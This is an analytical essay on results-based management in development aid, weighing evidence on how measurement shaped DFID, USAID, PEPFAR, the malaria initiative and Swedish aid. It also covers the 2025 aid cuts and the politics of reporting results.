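### Displacement inside programmes

Budget shares can't show whether a donor has changed the work it pays for under the same heading. *3 big problems with how we think about results and development* (Valters, 2015) gives an example from DFID, the British aid ministry. DFID promised that 10 million women and girls would get better access to security and justice services, and made each country office responsible for a share of the total. Local NGOs in Bangladesh told Valters they were bemused. All this spending would appear in a budget as governance, but an office can probably add women to the total faster by opening legal advice desks than by getting the police to take rape complaints seriously.

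Valters was responding to a 2015 report by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the watchdog that scrutinises British aid for Parliament. ICAI drew on 44 of its earlier reports to assess how well DFID achieved lasting change for poor people. It credited the results agenda with more disciplined measurement and better accountability. It also found that some of DFID's procedures had directed attention to the quantity of results over their quality, meaning short-term, measurable achievements over long-term effects. In Valters's summary, DFID knew better than ever when and where it was spending taxpayers' money, but not what the spending achieved.

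Roche, in *Taking the Results agenda to the next level?*, also quotes ICAI's finding that DFID's programmes lasted three years on average. ICAI thought that transformational change would often need several such programmes in a row, each putting in place some of the policies and institutions that the next would build on. It found that DFID did this well in many cases, but that its results management system didn't necessarily encourage it. Annual reviews could have helped staff to change course, but they tended to focus on whether the contractor had delivered efficiently. ICAI was also concerned that DFID's headline totals gave its partners the impression that it cared more about the number of people reached than about lasting change.

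ICAI's account is better evidence than the private assurances that DFID staff gave Barder. Roche is one of the results agenda's leading critics, but ICAI exists to check that aid is effective and had no obvious reason to share his views. Still, ICAI described where DFID's attention went and did not show that DFID had moved money out of institution building. Three-year programmes would also favour quick work even if nobody counted results.

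Eyben gives an example, from Ola Abu Al Ghaib, of the trouble short deadlines can cause. Abu Al Ghaib chaired a network of disabled women's groups that wanted to give its members time and space to build their confidence before they entered national politics to claim their rights. A UN agency committed to women's rights offered a grant, but insisted that within two years the network organise its members into a national coalition and deliver measurable policy change.

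Natsios would class policy reform as transformational, so the agency was not pushing the network towards service delivery. But its timetable left no room for the kind of transformation the Big Push Back cared about, in which excluded people gain power of their own. A few articulate leaders in the capital could perhaps have obtained a new regulation in two years while most members stayed at home. The story comes only from the grant recipient, and the agency might have replied that a network with no deadline could hold confidence workshops indefinitely. A sensible compromise would have been to agree on earlier signs of progress, such as how many members spoke at local meetings, and leave the policy goal for a later grant.

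Eyben also cites a study of women's rights organisations in Bangladesh and Ghana in which measurement had more mixed effects. Their leaders said that donors' insistence on management and reporting systems had made the organisations stronger, especially when the relationship was long and based on trust. The same tools discouraged ambitious plans when donors offered short, fluctuating project grants, pooled their money and had less direct contact with the groups. If that is right, longer grants could help such groups more than abolishing indicators would.

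Jasmine Gideon and Fenella Porter studied how two global public-private health partnerships had influenced thinking about women's health. By Eyben's account, they concluded that a focus on results seriously undermined gender equality in health because it treated women's health separately from the social and political conditions that shape it. For example, a partnership can count the women who give birth in a clinic without asking how many needed their husband's permission to go. Gideon and Porter wanted donors to monitor this social context as well. Their conclusion is about how policymakers understand women's health, so it doesn't show whether women in the places these partnerships served became healthier or freer. Researchers could find out by asking women, before and after a programme arrives, who decides when they see a doctor.

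### PEPFAR: what the programme counted

PEPFAR is Natsios's main example of a programme that produced excellent numbers but built few institutions. Bush asked Congress for enough money to prevent seven million HIV infections, treat at least two million people and care for millions of patients and orphans. The programme focused on 15 countries, 12 of them in Africa. Randall Tobias, who later closed USAID's evaluation centre, ran it from an office in the State Department. USAID spent about 65% of the money, and the health department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent the rest.

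Tobias designed a centralised programme that looked much the same in every country, partly because Congress required him to spend 55% of the funds on treatment and at least three quarters of that on antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying. Drugs therefore took at least 41% of the total. Another 15% went to palliative care and 20% to prevention, which left a tenth for everything else, including support for orphans. A manager who wanted to spend heavily on health ministries would have had trouble finding the money.

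The prevention rules fit badly with the idea that Congress simply pays for what it can count. For moral and political reasons, Congress required at least a third of the prevention money to go to programmes that encouraged abstinence. Whether such programmes cause people to abstain from sex is among the hardest things to measure in public health.

PEPFAR counted every person who came to a clinic for antiretroviral drugs. Natsios points out that many never came back, so the figure overstated how many people were on treatment. He is right, and the error matters because patients have to take the drugs for life. But better measures were available, such as the number of patients still collecting their drugs after a year, or the number whose blood tests showed very low levels of the virus. An agency that gave up counting because its first measure was poor would not have found out how many patients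 it was losing.

Natsios writes that in its first five years PEPFAR spent little on building institutions except in South Africa, whose government refused American money for antiretroviral drugs and told the United States to concentrate on training and capacity. Elsewhere, contractors and NGOs did much of the work and bypassed the health ministries, which could not have run a programme that large. In some countries they put up tents so that treatment could start almost at once. PEPFAR later claimed to have spent 32% of its budget on training. Natsios calls the claim misleading because much of the training was for health workers it had hired away from existing hospitals and clinics.

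#### Lives saved

Natsios calls PEPFAR a disaster relief programme in disguise and, judged as one, a great success. By 2023 the State Department was crediting it with saving 25 million lives. That total comes from a model that estimates how many people would have died without the programme. Nobody can count those deaths directly, and the estimate depends on how much treatment governments and other donors would have paid for if PEPFAR had not existed.

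Another study looked for the effect in adult deaths. In *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa*, Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) used household surveys from 27 African countries, nine of which were PEPFAR focus countries, and compared how adults' risk of dying changed in the two groups after the programme began. The odds of death were about 16% lower in the focus countries than the comparison predicted, which they estimated meant roughly 740,000 fewer deaths between 2004 and 2008. The United States did not choose the focus countries at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But the study counted deaths from every cause, so if PEPFAR had killed many adults by taking nurses away from other wards, those deaths would have reduced the measured benefit.

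#### Effects on other health services

Natsios suspected that PEPFAR had damaged fragile health services, but he had no data. Karen Grépin (*Health Affairs*, 2012) examined HIV aid to sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010 and found mixed effects. In some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers, more HIV aid was associated with fewer childhood vaccinations. But the aid may have improved some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests.

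Her findings support part of the critics' case. A large programme can draw scarce staff away from other work, and a donor that counts only its own patients won't notice. But vaccination is about as easy to count as HIV treatment, and it was displaced because both services needed the same nurses. Exempting institution building from indicators would not have helped, though counting vaccinations in the districts where PEPFAR worked might have helped.

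After Garrett's criticism, Congress insisted on more support for health systems when it renewed PEPFAR in 2008, and Natsios acknowledges that the Obama administration was carrying this out. So a programme with many indicators could take on institution building once legislators wanted it.

### The malaria initiative

Natsios ran USAID when Bush announced the malaria initiative in 2005, and he admits that he used the model he criticises. Members of Congress, Washington campaigners and other critics were attacking traditional aid. He told the White House that if it put USAID in charge, he would make the initiative as centralised, standardised, measurable and visible as PEPFAR. He then signed a memo, well known inside the agency, that dropped the usual practice of adapting programmes to each country.

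This is probably the most direct evidence of crowding out in his essay, because he explains a decision he made himself. He gave up local design to satisfy people who wanted visible results, but also because he had seen the State Department take charge of PEPFAR and wanted USAID to control the money. Rivalry between the two agencies therefore contributed to the choice, and he might have resisted the model if USAID had been less afraid of losing the work.

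Natsios accepts that the initiative reduced malaria. He even writes that it wiped out the disease on Zanzibar, although infections there only fell to very low levels. But he objects that the initiative left no local institutions able to keep malaria down. This is a serious objection, because malaria returns when spraying stops and bed nets wear out. Infection rates therefore have to be measured for years after a campaign, when a weak malaria office would allow them to rise again.

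### What happened when the money stopped

Natsios predicted in 2010 that if Congress cut PEPFAR and the malaria initiative in a tight budget year, both would collapse because they lacked local institutions to sustain them. This prediction contains two claims. The first, that services would stop when the money did, is nearly true by definition for a programme that buys drugs, because even an excellent ministry can't distribute drugs that nobody has paid for. The second, that weak institutions would be the reason, is more interesting. To test it, researchers need to compare countries that lost similar amounts of aid and had similar incomes but differed in how much of the work their own governments already did.

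The cuts came in 2025 in a way he had not expected, with the administration stopping payments while Congress kept appropriating money for HIV. On 20 January President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in development aid, and officials told many contractors to stop work. A waiver soon allowed PEPFAR to resume HIV treatment and work to prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies, but it excluded preventive drugs for most other people at risk. In December, *24 weeks, $4.7 billion spent* (Miolene and Tamonan, 2025) described a year in which the government blocked, suspended and cancelled programmes, then slowly began to pay again.

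According to Pew Research Center data, agencies paid out $47.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about $26 billion less than the year before, adjusted for inflation. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, they paid just under $7 billion for all kinds of aid, less than they had paid for health alone in 2025. These figures can't show how many patients went without treatment, because some governments replaced part of the money and some clinics had stocks.

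Natsios had named South Africa as the exception where PEPFAR built capacity. The United States paid for about 17% of the country's HIV programme, and the South African government bought most of the antiretroviral drugs itself, so patients could still get their pills from public clinics. But more than 8,000 health workers whom PEPFAR had paid lost their jobs, and several specialised clinics for gay men, sex workers and transgender people closed. According to National Health Laboratory Service data, tests of how well treatment was controlling the virus fell by up to 21% among some groups of patients in March and April 2025. In July the treasury provided 753 million rand to fill gaps, perhaps a tenth of what PEPFAR had been spending there each year.

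This partly supports Natsios, because the South African state continued what it already ran, and the services that depended on American-paid staff suffered most. But South Africa is much richer than most PEPFAR countries, so its ability to buy drugs may reflect its tax revenue more than any institution that donors helped to build. The support staff who lost their jobs included people who traced missing patients and kept records, so a programme that had concentrated on capacity still suddenly lost some of it. Nigeria has a weaker health system, but its parliament quickly added about $200 million to the 2025 health budget in response to the cuts. That money helps patients only after the finance ministry releases it and somebody spends it on drugs and staff.

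The largest estimates of harm come from models. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2025) estimated how death rates had varied with USAID funding in 133 countries and territories between 2001 and 2021, and projected that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection assumes that deaths will rise as aid falls much as they fell when aid rose. It would be too high if governments took over clinics quickly, and might be too low if health systems broke down suddenly. The figure isn't evidence that Natsios's prediction came true, because it is a forecast and the model doesn't compare countries by the strength of their institutions.

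The speed of the cuts makes a fair test harder. Almost any organisation would struggle if its largest funder left within days, including the ministries and local think tanks that Natsios wanted to support. He had imagined programmes failing because nobody had prepared a successor, but the 2025 cuts left no time for a handover even where a successor existed.

A slower transfer of health costs to governments may provide better evidence. By December 2025 the State Department had begun signing health compacts with governments, and larger sums were reaching countries again. Under Kenya's agreement, the United States is to provide up to $1.6 billion over five years while Kenya raises its health spending by $850 million. If Kenya keeps to that schedule, clinic records will show how many HIV patients are still in treatment as the government takes over the cost.

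## How much paperwork results systems create, and how staff handle it

Critics of results-based management say that reports so often take officers away from work with partners such as health ministries that planning has turned into paperwork for donors. The best-known figures are insiders' estimates from USAID, where a former mission director reckoned that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of the year. These estimates mix results reporting with work that any government agency has to do. Studies of aid staff suggest that the harm varies a good deal between offices, and that experienced officials can often limit it by bending the rules.

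### Eight months a year

Ken Schofield, who had run USAID's mission in the Philippines and later its policy bureau, described a field officer's year in an email to Natsios. In October and November, the first two months of the American fiscal year, officers reviewed and reported on past performance. From December through April, they worked on budget and implementation proposals, including a justification for Congress, a strategic plan and an operational plan. In August and September, when the year's money had finally arrived, they prepared and signed contracts and grants. This left technical experts little time to design new programmes or check on existing ones.

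Of the months in Schofield's email, only October and November were clearly spent on reporting results. An agency with no indicators would still have to defend its budget to Congress and sign contracts. The operational plans presumably contained targets, so measurement probably took more than two months in total, but the email doesn't show how much more.

Natsios also writes that a review under the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office introduced under President George W. Bush, generally took two months of the field staff's year. He quotes Schofield's email to illustrate the trouble with PART, so the two estimates probably overlap.

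| Estimate | Who made it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Almost eight months a year on reporting and budget processes | Schofield, from experience | Includes budgets, plans and contracts |
| Two months a year for a PART review | Natsios | Probably overlaps with Schofield's estimate |
| At least a third of career officers in compliance posts | Schofield, from personnel specialities | Covers much more than results reporting; omits local employees |
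| 400 standard indicators, rising to 1,100 by 2010 | Natsios | Doesn't show how many each mission had to report |
| Almost all of officers' time on routine requirements in 1988–89 | Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer, from talking to colleagues | Predates the 1993 results law |

Schofield's figure for compliance posts is the most reliable of these, because he calculated it from the specialities USAID had hired its officers for. But it includes procurement officers, whom USAID would still need if it abolished every indicator.

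Vreeland's recollection is awkward for Natsios, who opens his essay with it, because it describes a time at least four years before Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act. She had asked colleagues in the Africa bureau who were just back from the field how they divided their week among legal requirements, accounts, disputes with contractors, equipment stuck in customs, and real work with their local counterparts. The routine requirements took up nearly all of their time.

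Phyllis Dichter-Forbes, who led the team that put the act into practice at USAID, also found an agency already burdened by procedure. It had more than 46 manuals, and it could take up to 27 months after a new idea to get anyone into the field to work on it. Her team's map of the process circled a State Department conference room and extended into the hallway. The results system may well have added to the burden, but without a baseline nobody can say by how much.

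USAID also had fewer people to do the paperwork. Its permanent American staff fell from 4,058 in 1980 to 2,200 in 2001, and its spending more than doubled over the following years. Each officer would have had more forms to fill in even if Washington had never introduced a new one.

The complaint most specific to results reporting came from field staff on PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. They told Natsios that they spent virtually all their time filling out forms, adding up data and sending reports to Washington, which left none for visiting clinics or meeting local health officials. Their complaint is believable, because PEPFAR demanded an unusual amount of data. But overworked staff may exaggerate, and Natsios may not have been impartial, because he had lost control of the programme to the State Department.

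Natsios concedes that hardly anyone has studied how much staff time and public money measurement ought to take. He leaves open whether USAID was spending as much on oversight as on carrying out its programmes. Along with the new indicators, the State Department built a database that showed at the click of a button what USAID was spending on a programme. Natsios says it would have made his own job much easier.

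### From planning to compliance

A form that takes a long time to fill in can still be worth the trouble. If the staff of the hypothetical health district spend a week arguing over what "a working health office" means, they may end up with a better project. The critics claim that officials first choose figures to help them plan, and that other people then use those figures to check up on the officials.

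Brian Atwood, who ran USAID from 1993 to 1998, was proud of the agency's new measurement system and thought it helped managers decide what was working. By the second year, he says, the Inspector General was using it to shut down programmes that weren't working in the short term. Atwood says the Inspector General wanted goals set and measured every six months, whereas development staff knew that some work took five or ten years. He would have accepted interim benchmarks, but not closing a programme for missing one after six months.

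Career officers told Natsios that USAID also wanted its data to be accurate to within about 1%. In the invented district, a report that miscounted by two nurses out of 120 would have failed that standard. This is more precision than a manager needs to decide whether to run another course, though an officer who expects a visit from an auditor might need it.

Cathy Shutt, a development consultant who teaches at the University of Sussex, described a similar process at DFID in *Towards an Alternative Development Management Paradigm* (2016), a report for a Swedish government committee. The report draws partly on her own work on DFID programmes, and she warns readers that she once belonged to the Big Push Forward. In 2011, DFID's country offices had to offer headquarters a quantity of results for the years ahead. Staff then wrote these quantities into each programme's business case and into the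 tender documents for contractors. DFID reviewed every programme once a year, however small, and scored it against its targets. It called for corrective action on weak programmes and often for higher targets on successful ones.

Some of this was real planning, since staff had to examine the evidence for a design and compare it with alternatives. They often renegotiated the targets after signing the contract. But a contractor who expects a harder target after a good year has a reason to promise little, or to delay reporting some good results until the next review. Shutt concludes that the targets improved DFID's reporting but increased control and reduced attention to learning.

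An international meeting in Marrakesh in 2004 produced guidance that agencies should not penalise missed targets, and should use failures to adapt their programmes. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, later used a looser system than DFID's, assessing how its money had contributed to results achieved jointly with others. Shutt thinks an agency that works like this can be more relaxed about individual projects. But an agency has to control the count of vaccinated children all the way down to the clinic if it wants to claim a precise number as its own.

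Governments have had trouble with the same tools at home. Shutt cites a review of results-based management in the public services of 27 countries, most of which had struggled to move from counting activities and outputs to managing for outcomes, and to produce data good enough to base decisions on. In some places, notably parts of Eastern Europe, management reforms of this kind did improve services. A large review of the research found it hard to explain why the reforms worked in some places and not others, because governments had meant such different things by them.

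### Who finds the system useful

Brendan Whitty, one of the Big Push Forward's organisers, surveyed development staff for the network's 2015 book, and about 150 answered. (He is not Chris Whitty, who defended DFID's use of evidence on Duncan Green's blog.) Evaluation specialists and senior staff were more positive about results systems than programme officers were. Alexius and Vähämäki cite the survey as evidence that staff can find measurement helpful for monitoring, evaluation and learning.

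Whitty's respondents chose themselves, so their answers can't show what share of aid workers think the system does harm. A survey run by a critical network would probably attract people with a grievance, which makes the positive answers more interesting. It is understandable that the groups answered differently, because programme officers collect the figures that senior staff and evaluators use. A director who can compare thirty countries may get real value from a table that took each country office a week to compile, but neither the director nor the programme officer sees both the work and the benefit.

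Few respondents came from recipient countries. Such a survey would be unlikely to include the nursing school in the invented district, which has to keep the registers but gets little use out of the totals.

Whitty had no list of aid workers from which to draw a sample, but an aid agency has a list of its own staff. In 2013, DFID surveyed its staff about how they used evidence, and 446 of the 552 people it invited replied (DFID, 2013). The topics included their skills, the support they got from managers and the availability of research. DFID could also have asked them how many hours they had spent on results reports that month, and whether anyone had used the reports.

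### Monitoring and unfinished projects in Nigeria

Eyben cites a study of the Nigerian civil service as evidence that close control does harm. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined independent engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 government projects had been completed with a survey of how managers ran the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less.

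The study measures what officials delivered, so it is stronger evidence than another set of complaints about paperwork. But it compares management across organisations, and its 4,700 projects belonged to only 63 of them, so the comparison rests on far fewer cases than the number of projects suggests.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A government may monitor a ministry more closely because its clinics are half-built, and it may leave its most competent officials alone. Rasul and Rogger's published article uses the safer wording that autonomy is "positively associated" with completion. The working paper was published by the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation. The IGC's earlier summary, *Managing bureaucracy to improve public service delivery*, makes the stronger claim that autonomy increases completion and quality while performance-based incentives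 reduce completion.

The finding fits Natsios's proposal to move decisions to the field. It is less useful as an argument against measurement itself, since the researchers relied on engineers' measurements of the projects to discover that monitored organisations did worse. A donor acting on the result could give its officers more freedom during a project and send in an independent assessor at the end, which is close to the Cash on Delivery proposal. Most of the projects probably had physical outputs, given that engineers could assess them, so the study provides little evidence about work such as advising a justice ministry.

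### The same rules in seven Swedish cases

In their 2024 book on Swedish-funded aid, Alexius and Vähämäki found less obsessive measurement disorder than they had feared. They had expected staff to suffer more from it where there were more rules, further down the chain from the Swedish foreign ministry to local partners, and where consultants had sold an organisation more measurement tools.

The researchers chose different kinds of organisations to see whether the type made a difference. Two were public bodies, the environmental protection agency and the chemicals agency. The others were a university science programme, the trade union organisation Union to Union, a sex education association, the civil society group Forum Syd, and the truck maker Volvo. The researchers read contracts, evaluations and emails, and held interviews that usually lasted one to two hours. Three master's students helped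 with two of the cases, following the money from Sweden to organisations in developing countries.

The first guess was wrong, since organisations under similar rules had quite different experiences of them, and in a few cases closer oversight increased trust. The evidence on the second was mixed. Some consultants had made matters worse, while others had talked their clients out of needless controls.

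Alexius and Vähämäki conclude that the disorder is a personal experience of too much regulation, which nobody can verify from outside. This is a weaker answer to Natsios than it seems. Interviews are a good way to learn how officials feel about rules, but Natsios complains that useful work doesn't get done, and that can happen even when officials are content with the rules. The interviewees also tended to say that overregulation happened to other people, somewhere else or in the past, which the researchers think was a way of coping with anxiety. If so, the interviews probably understate the problem.

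#### What made the difference

The interviews are more useful for explaining why the same kind of rule helps one office and hurts another. A toxicologist at the chemicals agency remembered when the annual report was mostly a formality. Now someone at Sida read it carefully and sent back useful comments, which he thought was good for everyone. But he said Sida might also call to discuss a small budget item that ran over by 10,000 kronor, roughly $1,000. He thought the level of detail was now about right and didn't want any more.

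In a group interview, staff from several public agencies complained less about the amount of reporting than about not knowing what Sida wanted. They said new Sida staff kept coming to meetings and contradicting what their colleagues had said at the previous one. One official wanted to try a narrative report with a few examples, but couldn't find out whether Sida would accept it. Keeping the same programme officer for a few years might have solved that problem, but cutting the number of indicators wouldn't have.

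One Sida programme officer demanded that Union to Union use a particular results table, although Sida's rules did not require this of partners and its director-general had clearly said so. Union to Union's reports and evaluations already showed good results.

*Appendix 2* (2024) of the book lists conditions under which controls tend to weaken an organisation's work. USAID, as Natsios describes it, met nearly all of them.

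| Condition | USAID by Natsios's account |
|---|---|
| Outsiders attack the agency, and it responds with more measurement | Atwood embraced the 1993 law while the State Department was trying to absorb USAID |
| Decision-makers can't wait for results | The Inspector General wanted goals every six months |
| Many staff are new or soon move on | USAID shed 404 senior officers between 1992 and 1996; by 2009, mission directors had under ten years' service on average |
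| Staff have no slack time | Spending more than doubled after 2001, but the workforce stayed small |
| Generalists with technical skills replace specialists | Accountants, lawyers and procurement officers rose to run missions |

This suggests that USAID is a poor guide to results systems in general. It was short of staff and afraid of being abolished, and Natsios himself says that other American agencies had better political protection and could resist the more extreme demands. But he also argues that the drive for results and the staff cuts both came from the effort to reinvent government in the 1990s. If he is right, other countries that push for results may also cut staff, and USAID would be less of an exception.

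### Pragmatic bureaucracy

*Pragmatic Bureaucracy*, the book's closing chapter (Alexius and Vähämäki 2024), describes how experienced officials decide when to follow the rules and when to bend them. They try to avoid the extremes of treating a completed form as the purpose of the job and of doing as they like, which leaves room for corruption and favouring friends.

A pragmatic official may translate between a partner and the donor. On a field visit, for example, an officer from the chemicals agency noticed an achievement that a project's local staff had left out of their report, and helped them add it. Officials may also let the actual work differ somewhat from the formal plan. A Sida employee wrote in 2013 that much of the unwritten knowledge staff build up at the agency is about how to bend the rules, and that the system might come to a standstill without that knowledge.

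This takes time, money and a willingness to take risks. One official at Kommunal, a Swedish trade union, travelled 135 days a year and told partners not to be afraid to admit what was going wrong. A manager at Sida once let an organisation develop a proposal despite not fully trusting it, and the resulting project was still running when the researchers wrote about it. They offer this as an example of sensible risk-taking, but a fair test would also include officials who took similar risks and lost the money.

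In 2017, Sida eased its requirements and formally allowed programme officers more discretion, but many hesitated to use it, and some of the less experienced ones added new requirements of their own. Alexius and Vähämäki attribute this to what they call the trust paradox, in which people often base their trust on rules and measurements even though many see these as obstacles to trust. An inexperienced officer who worries about a scandal over taxpayers' money may find a results table reassuring, and may put it back if headquarters removes it.

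#### What partners and staff gained

Some staff wanted the controls. An official at Kommunal said they gave her a sense of security, because she would hate to see anyone misuse tax money or her own members' fees. An adviser at Sida defended even box-ticking, arguing that when a form asks programme officers whether they have thought about an issue, they and the partner often start to think about it.

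Leaders of some women's rights organisations that receive aid in Bangladesh and Ghana similarly said that donors' reporting systems had strengthened their organisations. In a study of Swedish aid that Shutt cites, foreign ministry staff mainly wanted data to show parliament. Staff at Sida and at partner organisations in Uganda also saw a chance to learn and to answer to citizens in Sweden and Uganda.

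Some of this testimony is specific enough to take seriously, even though an organisation that depends on a donor has a motive to praise the donor's forms. The toxicologist, for instance, said reporting had improved because somebody had begun to read the reports, and a moment later he criticised the same donor's attention to small sums.

### Playing the game

People who came to the Big Push Forward's meetings told its organisers similar stories of politically alert staff who went along with results systems while using them for their own ends. The organisers called this "playing the game to change the rules" and used the phrase, with a question mark, in the subtitle of their 2015 book.

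In the invented district, the donor might insist on a quarterly figure for the health office. An adviser who wants local mothers to have more influence could propose the share of their complaints that the office answers within a month. This would give the donor its number and require the office to start listening to complaints. If it works, other districts may copy the indicator, and the donor may come to see complaints as a normal thing to measure. The adviser would then have changed the rules a little, whereas relabelling the existing meetings with mothers as "training sessions" would only have been playing the game.

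Much of this work falls to what critics call the "squeezed middle", the people in agencies and large NGOs who have to meet donors' demands while working with local partners. They may shield a small partner by listening to its account of the year and writing the results table themselves. The partner can then continue its work, and may never know what the donor asked for.

People in the middle of the aid chain can also add to the burden. Alexius and Vähämäki found that the same official often acted as a recipient one day and a donor the next, and saw less need for flexibility when acting as the donor. A consultant told them about a Swedish civil society organisation whose field offices faced a "crazy" number of requirements, while its head office could not process the information they sent back. The head office staff meant well, but the consultant thought they had perhaps never run a project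 in the field.

### What the workarounds hide

Critics reasonably object that if staff contain the harm by quietly repairing a bad system, the people with the power to change it see only tidy reports. A minister who reads that every programme has a full set of indicators and that most are on track will conclude that the system works, and may well ask for more of it.

Eyben has argued that officials who rely on informal relationships, whom she calls "closet relationists", have to hide it. They may learn from a trusted local contact that a ministry is about to drop a reform, but they have to justify any decision based on this in the language of targets and indicators. Alexius and Vähämäki saw signs of this too. Officials acting for a donor rarely mentioned individuals they trusted, probably because they feared looking careless or corrupt. New staff who read the files would not learn how their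 predecessors had actually made decisions.

Some workarounds also leave false figures in the record. The chemicals officer helped a partner report something true, but Wilson's subordinates produce statistics to keep their managers happy. If the contractor in the invented district counts phone calls as inspections, headquarters will add them to real inspections from other countries and give the total to a minister. A researcher may later conclude from the same figures that inspections don't reduce child deaths.

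This kind of protection is also uneven, because it depends on the programme officer. An experienced officer gives a small organisation sympathy and a quick phone call, while a nervous beginner demands another table. Partners with good connections are likely to do better, which written rules are partly meant to prevent. Experienced officers may also be getting scarcer. Alexius and Vähämäki say that Swedish aid now employs more controllers and fewer programme officers than it used to, and suspect that it has fewer pragmatic bureaucrats as a result.

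At Sida in 2017, managers who knew about the problem relaxed the rules, but some of their staff tightened them again. Defenders of the workarounds could cite this as evidence that openness alone doesn't produce good judgement. But the managers could act only because critics had complained in public. On balance, the critics are right that a bad results system should be changed even when skilful staff can work around it, though the staff's skill is a good reason to doubt that every such system ruins the work it measures.

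### Counting the hours

An agency could find out cheaply how long reporting takes by asking a random sample of officers and partner organisations to log their hours for a few weeks spread over the year. The log would need separate entries for results reports, accounts, procurement and budget requests, because Schofield's estimate combines them. The sample should include partners in recipient countries from the start. The officers' managers should see only totals, or people will record the hours they think they should have worked.

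Counting the hours staff spend on reporting doesn't show whether the reporting is useful. A reviewer could check by taking a few hundred indicators at random and asking who had looked at each one in the past year and what they had done differently because of it. An indicator that took forty offices a day each and changed nothing would be easy to drop, while one that had led an office to move nurses to an unstaffed clinic might justify a week of work.

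False records need a different check. Independent assessors could visit a sample of projects and compare what they find with the reported figures. Engineers' assessments made this comparison possible in Nigeria. If the findings mostly match the figures, staff are probably limiting the harm honestly. Large gaps, especially in offices whose staff say they cope well, would mean that the critics are right about what those reports conceal.

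## Does reporting results win political support for aid?

Defenders of results reporting say that taxpayers and legislators will keep funding aid only if they can see what it achieves. Critics reply that politically weak agencies report far more than anyone asked for and gain little from it. The histories of USAID, DFID and the Swedish aid agency Sida suggest that announcing tougher measurement can quieten an agency's critics for a few years, but they contain no clear case of published results saving an agency from a government that wanted to close it.

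### USAID takes a double dose

President Clinton signed the Government Performance and Results Act in August 1993, with support from both parties. It gave agencies about four years to test the new requirements before they had to submit annual performance plans. The law's designers told Natsios that it left each agency a good deal of freedom to choose its own indicators.

Brian Atwood, who ran USAID at the time, did not think he could wait. In February 1995 Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, suggested absorbing USAID into the State Department. Senator Jesse Helms, who had compared foreign aid to throwing tax dollars down a "foreign rat hole", supported the idea. Atwood believed that a merger would destroy the American development programme, and to prevent it he needed allies in the White House, which was promoting the results law. Resisting the law would give the agency's opponents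 another argument for the merger, while embracing it might prove to them that aid worked.

By fiscal year 1996 USAID had a set of indicators and required its country missions to report results every year. A former senior official at the White House budget office told Natsios that the agency had taken "a double or triple dose" of the law and applied numbers where they made no sense.

Fear of the merger probably doesn't explain all of this. Phyllis Dichter-Forbes, who led the reform team, got her main idea on a flight to Nepal in 1994, when she saw the man next to her reading *Reengineering the Corporation*. This bestseller advised companies to rebuild their systems from scratch around what their customers wanted. She recommended the approach to USAID's managers, which raised the question of who the agency's customers were. Natsios thinks they should have been people in poor countries but in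 practice were the watchdogs in Washington.

USAID stayed independent. Congress abolished two other foreign-policy agencies, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the United States Information Agency, and the State Department absorbed them in 1999. Natsios credits Hillary Clinton, then first lady, with saving USAID, though a defender of measurement could credit Atwood's strategy. But the results law also applied to the two abolished agencies.

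USAID's best marks for reporting also came too late to influence the law Congress passed in 1998 to reorganise the foreign-policy agencies. In 1999 five researchers at the Mercatus Center, part of George Mason University, designed a scorecard for the reports that agencies were legally required to write, and ranked USAID first of 24. They graded the reports, which can be excellent even when the programmes they describe are poor. According to Natsios, critics continued to accuse USAID of being unable to show results.

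USAID's inspectors could also use the figures against the agency, by pointing to the missed six-month targets that Atwood complained about. A weak agency takes this risk whenever it publishes more targets than it has to, because a hostile reader can attack it over just a few missed ones.

Atwood's enthusiasm for measurement didn't protect his staff either. USAID shed nearly a third of its workforce in the mid-1990s, closed 26 field missions and then stopped hiring for five years. Natsios blames both the results law and the campaign to "reinvent government". The law is the less likely cause, because Clinton had promised in June 1992, more than a year before he signed the law, to cut at least 100,000 federal jobs.

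The demand for results didn't go away either. Officials under George W. Bush joked that the president had three priorities, "results, results, results". In 2009, after sixteen years of plans and indicators, Senator Robert Menendez still told a hearing on foreign aid that Congress needed to see results.

### DFID and its protected budget

Valters and Whitty interviewed more than 60 people, including former ministers and senior officials, for their history of DFID. They found that ministers often changed how the department managed aid because of their own convictions and their party's needs, and paid less attention to what the work required.

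Clare Short, DFID's first secretary of state, took office in 1997 with a large Labour majority. The Treasury demanded a results system when it agreed to increase her budget, so she built one around international targets for reducing poverty. DFID claimed only to contribute to these targets, alongside other donors and the recipient countries. Parliament's committee on international development complained that nobody could tell what DFID had achieved on its own. Short could tolerate the complaint because Tony Blair and Gordon Brown supported her, the department was fairly small, and aid was popular. One former official said the public had given the government a "licence to spend" that wore away over the next fifteen years.

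In 2004 Hilary Benn, who then ran the department, and Brown, the finance minister, agreed to raise aid to 0.7% of national income by 2013. The Conservative-led coalition that took office in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, kept the promise while cutting most other budgets. Between 2010–11 and 2016–17, DFID's spending rose by 24%, while spending by departments outside health, education and defence fell by an average of 28%.

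The 0.7% target therefore protected DFID and made it conspicuous. Valters and Whitty searched for articles about the department in the *Daily Mail*, a right-wing newspaper that campaigned against the aid budget. They found no more than 11 a year between 1997 and 2009, then 20 in 2010, 26 in 2011 and 36 in 2012.

#### Something for ministers to say

Labour ministers had begun looking for better answers before the election. Shriti Vadera, a junior minister who had been an investment banker, was dismayed by how little information she had when she approved projects. DFID's statisticians proposed 15 indicators that could be added up across countries. The department also hired a former journalist from *The Sun*, a tabloid, to write stories that would pass what staff called "the Granny test".

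Andrew Mitchell, the Conservative who took over DFID in 2010, centred his policy on results. He told Valters and Whitty that he had asked himself what a centre-right development policy would look like, and that the answer "was clearly the results agenda." DFID's country offices had to bid for money by offering results. Mitchell imagined staff in the Ethiopian office phoning the Rwandan office to ask how it got girls into school for £40 a year when they couldn't do it for less than £60. Statisticians turned the winning bids into 28 indicators, and DFID presented the totals to the public as commitments.

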